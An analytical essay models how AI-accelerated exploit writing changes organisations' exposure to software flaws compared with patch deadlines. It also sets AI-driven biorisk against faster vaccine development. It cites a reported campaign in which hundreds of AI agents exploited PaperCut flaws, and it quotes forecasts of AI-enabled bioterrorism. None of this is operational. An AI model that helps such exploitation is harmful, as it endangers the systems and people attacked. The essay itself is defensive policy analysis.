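### Exposed days in four cases

An organisation is exposed to a flaw from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day it installs the patch. If it patches first, its exposure is zero:

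exposure = max(0, installation time − exploit time)

Both times run from the day the flaw becomes public. The expected loss is then:

expected loss = number of flaws × exposure × daily chance of attack × loss per attack

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, uses the same measure of exposure in a simulation of company networks.

Suppose an organisation has 100 flaws to patch in a year. Attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of breaking in through each exposed flaw, and a break-in costs $1 million. The organisation takes 43 days to install a patch, which is Verizon's median for flaws on CISA's list. A deadline would cut that to 14 days, the limit CISA set in 2021. The other figures are illustrative.

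| Case | Days to install | Days to exploit | Exposed days | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 43 | 30 | 13 | $1.3 million |
| AI speeds up attackers | 43 | 2 | 41 | $4.1 million |
| Deadline, slow attackers | 14 | 30 | 0 | $0 |
| Deadline and fast attackers | 14 | 2 | 12 | $1.2 million |

The deadline cuts exposure by 13 days when attackers are slow and 29 when they are fast, so faster AI more than doubles its value. But with both the deadline and faster AI, the organisation is exposed for about as many days as it was with neither.

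Two days is not a pessimistic guess. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws, broke into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 machines.

The zero in the table is too low because it is based on every exploit taking the average time. If half the exploits are ready on the first day and half after 60 days, the average is still 30 days. Exposure at the starting point is then 21.5 days instead of 13, and the deadline cuts it to seven days instead of zero.

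AI might also speed up installation. If it made both installation and exploit development ten times faster, installation would take 4.3 days and exploits three, leaving 1.3 days of exposure. The danger comes from AI that speeds up attackers while installation stays slow. If exploits take two days, the organisation has to install patches within 15 days to return to its original 13 days of exposure.

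### When more flaws arrive than staff can fix

The formula uses a fixed installation time, but installation takes longer if work piles up. Suppose a team fixes flaws in the order they arrive and starts the year with no backlog.

| Flaws arriving per week | Flaws fixed per week | Backlog after a year | Wait for the newest flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 520 | 6 weeks |
| 200 | 90 | 5,720 | 64 weeks |
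| 200 | 135 | 3,380 | 25 weeks |
| 200 | 180 | 1,040 | 6 weeks |
| 200 | 210 | 0 | Under a week |

In the second row, arrivals have doubled and the wait is more than ten times as long. AI that makes the team 50% faster shortens the wait, but only to about half a year. The backlog stops growing only when the team can fix flaws at least as fast as they arrive.

This would matter less if the surge were temporary. Faghani distinguishes between AI working through old flaws, which eventually run low, and new code continuously adding flaws. A team could hire contractors for a temporary surge, but would need more staff, better automation or safer code for a permanent one.

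A deadline can change the order of work without adding staff. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, tested this on bug records from Apache and Mozilla. With the same capacity, handling the most severe bugs first shortened the time that critical ones stayed open by 227 days at Apache and 59 days at Mozilla. These results come partly from modelling and depend on correct severity ratings, which the NetScaler flaw lacked.

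Faghani's simulation also supports adding repair capacity. Doubling it lowered the risk score to 0.66, compared with 0.83 for weakening the links between systems by 60%. Doing both lowered it to 0.62. Repair capacity did better here in a network with a few highly connected systems, although the paper's abstract says that weakening links can work better than faster repair in such networks. The data are synthetic, so the ranking of the options is more useful than the scores.

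Cheaper discovery does little to lower the cost of a fix. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the full cost of a search, including generating and checking candidates and preparing and reviewing fixes, by the number of genuine flaws it produces. Suppose a model generates 1,000 candidates at $10 each, checking costs $200 each, half are genuine, and preparing and reviewing each fix costs $800. Each fix then costs $1,220, and free candidates would lower that only to $1,200. A more accurate model would help more. If 90% of the candidates were genuine, each fix would cost about $1,030.

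### Writing patches or installing them

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, asked which kind of automation would protect the most computers. Their brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws on equations in a technical paper of the same name. They fitted curves to historical data on three delays:

- **Writing the patch.** Makers had a patch ready at disclosure for 78% of flaws. For the rest, most patches followed within two months.
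- **Installing it.** The share of computers still unpatched after *t* days is e^(−*t*/144), so about half are patched after 100 days.
- **Writing the exploit.** The share of flaws with an exploit after *t* days is 0.135 × *t*^0.349 × e^(−0.00079*t*), which is about half after 50 days.

The fraction of computers that attackers can break into is the unpatched share multiplied by the share with an exploit. For flaws that became public before a patch existed, this fraction peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

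| Change | Effect on exposed computers |
|---|---|
| Patches written instantly | Peak about 13% lower; about 20% fewer exposed on day 100 |
| Patches installed five times faster | Peak about 25% lower; roughly a quarter as many exposed on day 100 |
| Exploits written instantly | 60% more exposed on day 100 |
| Exploits and patches both written instantly | 30% more exposed on day 100 |

The brief says faster installation has a day-100 effect of a "400 percent" decrease, which is impossible, but the equations give roughly a fourfold drop. The last row matters most for this comparison. Even if AI helps both sides equally with writing code, defenders lose ground because they still have to install the result. If installation were also five times faster, only about 3% of computers would be exposed on day 100 under the same equations, though all of them would still be exposed on the first day.

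The data are old, and the share of flaws with a patch ready at disclosure may be falling. Software makers had most patches ready because they could keep up with the reports, but Project Glasswing suggests that many volunteer maintainers no longer can. If the share does fall, patch writing will matter more than Lohn and Jackson found. Lohn returned to the subject in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), which weighs arguments on each side.

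### When both sides get better AI

In several newer models, attackers and defenders improve equally. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats flaws as a queue, which a flaw leaves when someone patches it or an attacker uses it. When AI made flaws arrive four times as fast and made both sides four times as fast, successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When defenders got no AI, the rate was 13.23.

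The fourfold rise means only that the same contest is running four times as fast. The rise would not last if AI were mostly working through a fixed stock of old flaws. The reported levels also look too low. In the starting case, five flaws arrive per unit of time and staff can patch at most 2.5, so attackers should eventually get at least 2.5. The same arithmetic gives at least 17.5 when only attackers have AI, which would make that case worse than reported.

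In Cosandal and colleagues' model, the number of attackers grows while a flaw stays open, because each attacker draws in others. In the starting case, attackers multiply at a rate of 0.15, which is lower than the rates at which defenders discover flaws (0.25) and clear them (0.20), and each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. Doubling AI on both sides raises the attackers' growth rate to 0.55 but the defenders' discovery rate to only 0.50. The average number of exploits per flaw then becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay hidden for a very long time and attract very many attackers.

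This result favours better discovery by defenders, unlike those of most of the other models. It is fragile, because the average would stay finite if defenders became 2.3 times faster instead of twice as fast, or if attackers gradually lost interest.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models attackers, defenders and an AI company that decides who gets a new AI model first. Attackers have to find a flaw and write an exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and wait for users to install it. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview together, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and defenders' total losses barely changed. When defenders got Mythos 24 weeks before attackers did, their losses fell by about a quarter.

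How much defenders gain therefore depends mostly on how far ahead of attackers they are. The 24-week estimate is uncertain, because the researchers took the models' abilities from a panel of AI personas and chose the penalty for delay themselves. But it is close to the existing head start. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, cites an October estimate by Epoch AI that models anyone can download are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities.

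Landolt and colleagues found that writing and testing patches mattered most among the abilities they varied, which seems to contradict Lohn and Jackson. However, they held installation time fixed in that comparison, at nine weeks to reach every user. When they varied it separately, attackers stopped getting useful clues from released patches if every user had the patch within about 16 days. A 14-day deadline would meet that threshold, so a patch written by a better model is worth more where a deadline is in force.

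Timothée Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's review of Mythos, has the most optimistic view of discovery. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, he estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier tools have probably found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined. If so, attackers will eventually run out of new flaws, though he expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult because patches spread slowly.

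Lohn and Jackson were more worried about discovery. In their equations, a tool that only searches faster runs out of flaws to find, while a more creative one keeps finding new ones for attackers to use. Checking whether later models find many severe flaws in code that Mythos has already searched would help to settle which case applies.

### The ratio for software

Working out a patch deadline's defence per unit of risk requires an estimate of the harm it adds. If each hurried patch has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, patching 100 flaws adds $200,000 in expected harm.

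The net effect of faster AI progress is harder to estimate. Suppose it lets makers remove a share *f* of the flaws before attackers can use them, but cuts the time to exploit the rest from 30 days to two. It would then prevent *f* × $1.3 million in losses and add (1 − *f*) × $2.8 million.

| Measure | Harm prevented | New harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline, slow attackers | $1.3 million | $0.2 million | 6.5 |
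| Deadline, fast attackers | $2.9 million | $0.2 million | 14.5 |
| Faster AI that removes 50% of flaws | $0.65 million | $1.4 million | 0.5 |
| Faster AI that removes 75% of flaws | $0.98 million | $0.7 million | 1.4 |

Faster AI adds as much defence as risk when it removes about 68% of the flaws. Chauvin's estimate is just above that, but it counts flaws found rather than flaws removed. If only half of the fixes reached users, a model that found 75% of flaws would remove 37.5%, and the ratio of defence gained to risk added would fall to about 0.3.

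Faster AI looks better when exploit times vary. If half the exploits are ready on the first day, it breaks even at 48%, or at 42% if a 14-day deadline is already in force. These figures also assume that attackers get the model as soon as defenders do. If makers got it first, they could remove many flaws while exploits were still slow.

The deadline's ratio of defence gained to risk added depends on where it applies. If an outage cost $10 million, as it might at a hospital, the deadline would add $2 million in harm. It would then do more harm than good against slow attackers (a ratio of 0.65) but would still be worthwhile against fast ones (1.45). A full count would also include the risks of other uptake policies, such as a leak from the EU's store of reported flaws.

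### Where the ratio breaks down

A measure that adds very little harm can have a misleadingly high ratio. If a warning campaign prevents $50,000 of harm and causes $10, its ratio is 5,000, far above the deadline's 14.5. But the deadline's net gain is $2.7 million, while the campaign's is less than $50,000. The ratio is more useful for rejecting measures that do net harm than for ranking the rest.

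Uptake also scores zero where no defence exists, as with approved vaccines for Bundibugyo in May 2026.

Rare catastrophes are the most serious problem for this comparison. Suppose a year of faster AI prevents $5 billion of harm but adds a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The added expected harm is $10 billion, so the ratio of harm prevented to harm added is 0.5. If the chance is one in 100,000, the ratio is 5. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so this calculation isn't enough to determine whether the benefit exceeds the risk. Some people would also refuse a small chance of an irreversible disaster even if the expected benefit were larger than the expected harm.

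Some gains depend on both routes at once. One way to divide the credit is to average each change's effect when it comes first and when it comes second. The deadline saves 13 days if it comes first and 29 if it follows faster AI, an average of 21. Faster exploits add 28 days if they come first and 12 if they follow the deadline, an average of 20. The two averages give a net saving of one day, which matches the fall from 13 days to 12. But the deadline would have saved only 13 days if attackers had stayed slow.

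A single ratio also does not suit every target. War on the Rocks published an argument that policymakers should look for especially vulnerable targets in specific situations instead of asking whether AI favours attack or defence overall. The hospital example supports this, because the same deadline can be good for a software company and bad for an intensive care unit.

### The same comparison for biology

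The exposure formula fits an epidemic poorly because infections multiply. In a model of Covid-19 in Rio de Janeiro, starting vaccination 30 days earlier and giving doses about 25% faster would have prevented 31,657 deaths, about 45% of the deaths that occurred after vaccination actually began (*Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*). Estimating the lives saved per day of earlier vaccination is simpler.

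Barnsley and colleagues estimated that a COVID-19 vaccine available after 100 days would have prevented 8.3 million more deaths. It would have arrived about 230 days before the first dose was given outside a trial, which works out to roughly 36,000 deaths prevented for each day saved. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the real campaign prevented 14.4 million deaths in a year, or about 39,000 a day.

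If the chance of a pandemic on that scale is 2% a year, each day saved is worth about 720 expected lives a year. Designing Moderna's vaccine took two days, so a model that designed it instantly would save about 1,400 expected lives a year. Uganda's preparations saved about 60 days in starting a trial. Similar preparations would save about 43,000 expected lives a year if they always suited the virus. They often won't, but they would still save about 4,300 if they suited it one time in ten.

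*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, estimates the risk that AI adds, which can be compared with these gains. The median of 46 experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The experts expected the risk to fall to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

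GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a larger figure for attackers acting alone. If AI greatly increased the number of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the assumed size of the epidemic.

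Faster AI would have to shorten the wait for a pandemic vaccine by just under two days to offset 1,200 expected deaths, and by 17 days to offset 12,000. Designing the vaccine instantly might save enough time to offset the lower estimate but not the higher one. AI would more easily save 17 days by shortening trials, which requires regulators' agreement, or by producing a drug that works against many viruses.

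These forecasts are informed guesses, and the trial with novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. But the best model of early 2025 seems to have already met the experts' virology condition. If the forecasts are right, some of the added risk already exists, and slowing AI would not remove it. Screening DNA orders would reduce that risk however fast AI progresses.

Stored doses and trained trial staff create little new danger, so their ratios of defence to risk are too high to be informative. A better test is how often they would suit the next outbreak and how many lives they would save for the money. Authorising a product early for healthy people, however, carries a real risk of side effects, which needs its own estimate.

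### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

| Assumption | Value in the examples | What would change the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that AI removes in time | 50–75% | Above about 97%, faster AI beats the deadline's ratio |
| Chance that a hurried patch causes a $1 million outage | 0.2% | Above about 2%, AI that removes 75% of flaws does better |
| Installation time with better AI | 43 days | At 15 days or less, AI adds no exposure |
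| Share of pandemics that preparations suit | 10–100% | Below about 3%, instant vaccine design saves more lives |

The threshold for installation time is probably the easiest to reach in software. If an AI agent could safely install patches within 15 days, faster AI would itself speed the uptake of defences. The first threshold is far above even Chauvin's estimate, but AI needs to pass only 68% to do more good than harm.

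The examples use a constant daily chance of attack, but AI could raise it. Chauvin notes that CISA added about 240 exploited flaws to its catalog in 2025, while researchers rated about 4,000 as critical. If AI gave attackers time to exploit all the critical ones, about 17 times as many flaws could come under attack. Slow installation would then do much more harm, and the deadline would be more valuable.

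*AI in Cyber Conflict*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, argues by contrast that AI is better suited to defence than attack, because defence needs fast and accurate detection while attack needs creativity and deception. If better detection stopped 68% of the extra break-ins that fast exploits make possible, faster AI would add less than $1 million of harm instead of $2.8 million. Mythos's skill at writing exploits is evidence against the claim that AI is weak at attack, but it does not show that AI is weak at detection.

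The cost of running AI may also matter. The US think tank CNAS (2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford to run the strongest AI across all their systems, while attackers can choose one part to target. Rising costs would lower the share of flaws that defenders remove and weaken the case for faster AI progress. Falling costs would help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have more code to search.

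### How soon each route helps

| Measure | When it can start to help |
|---|---|
| Warnings and free scans | Within days or weeks |
| Three-day patch limit | From 7 December 2026, at US federal agencies |
| Wider use of models already on sale | Within weeks, where a company owns the code |
| A stronger model | After months of training and testing, then more time to install its fixes |
| EU product duties | From December 2027, as new products replace old ones |
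| Trial plans and stored doses | After months or years of preparation, then within days of an outbreak |
| A new drug designed with AI | Typically seven to eight years, or less with emergency authorisation |

A slower route can still save more in total if its effect is larger. Suppose a deadline saves $200,000 a month from the first month, while a new model saves $400,000 a month from the sixth. The model's total savings overtake the deadline's in month 11. If the model's fixes took another six months to reach users, its savings would not overtake the deadline's until month 23, and by then attackers might have a similar model.

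Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that in June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged company boards to act within months, not years. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months, which fits that timescale. In the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues recommend, an organisation that takes 43 days to install patches can complete three consecutive rounds, while one that takes 14 days can complete 12.

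A vaccine developer could also benefit from the same head start. At Moderna's 2020 pace, designing a vaccine, making a first batch and completing early human trials would take 198 days, or about six and a half months. The efficacy trial would still have to wait for an outbreak, but the doses could already be in storage.
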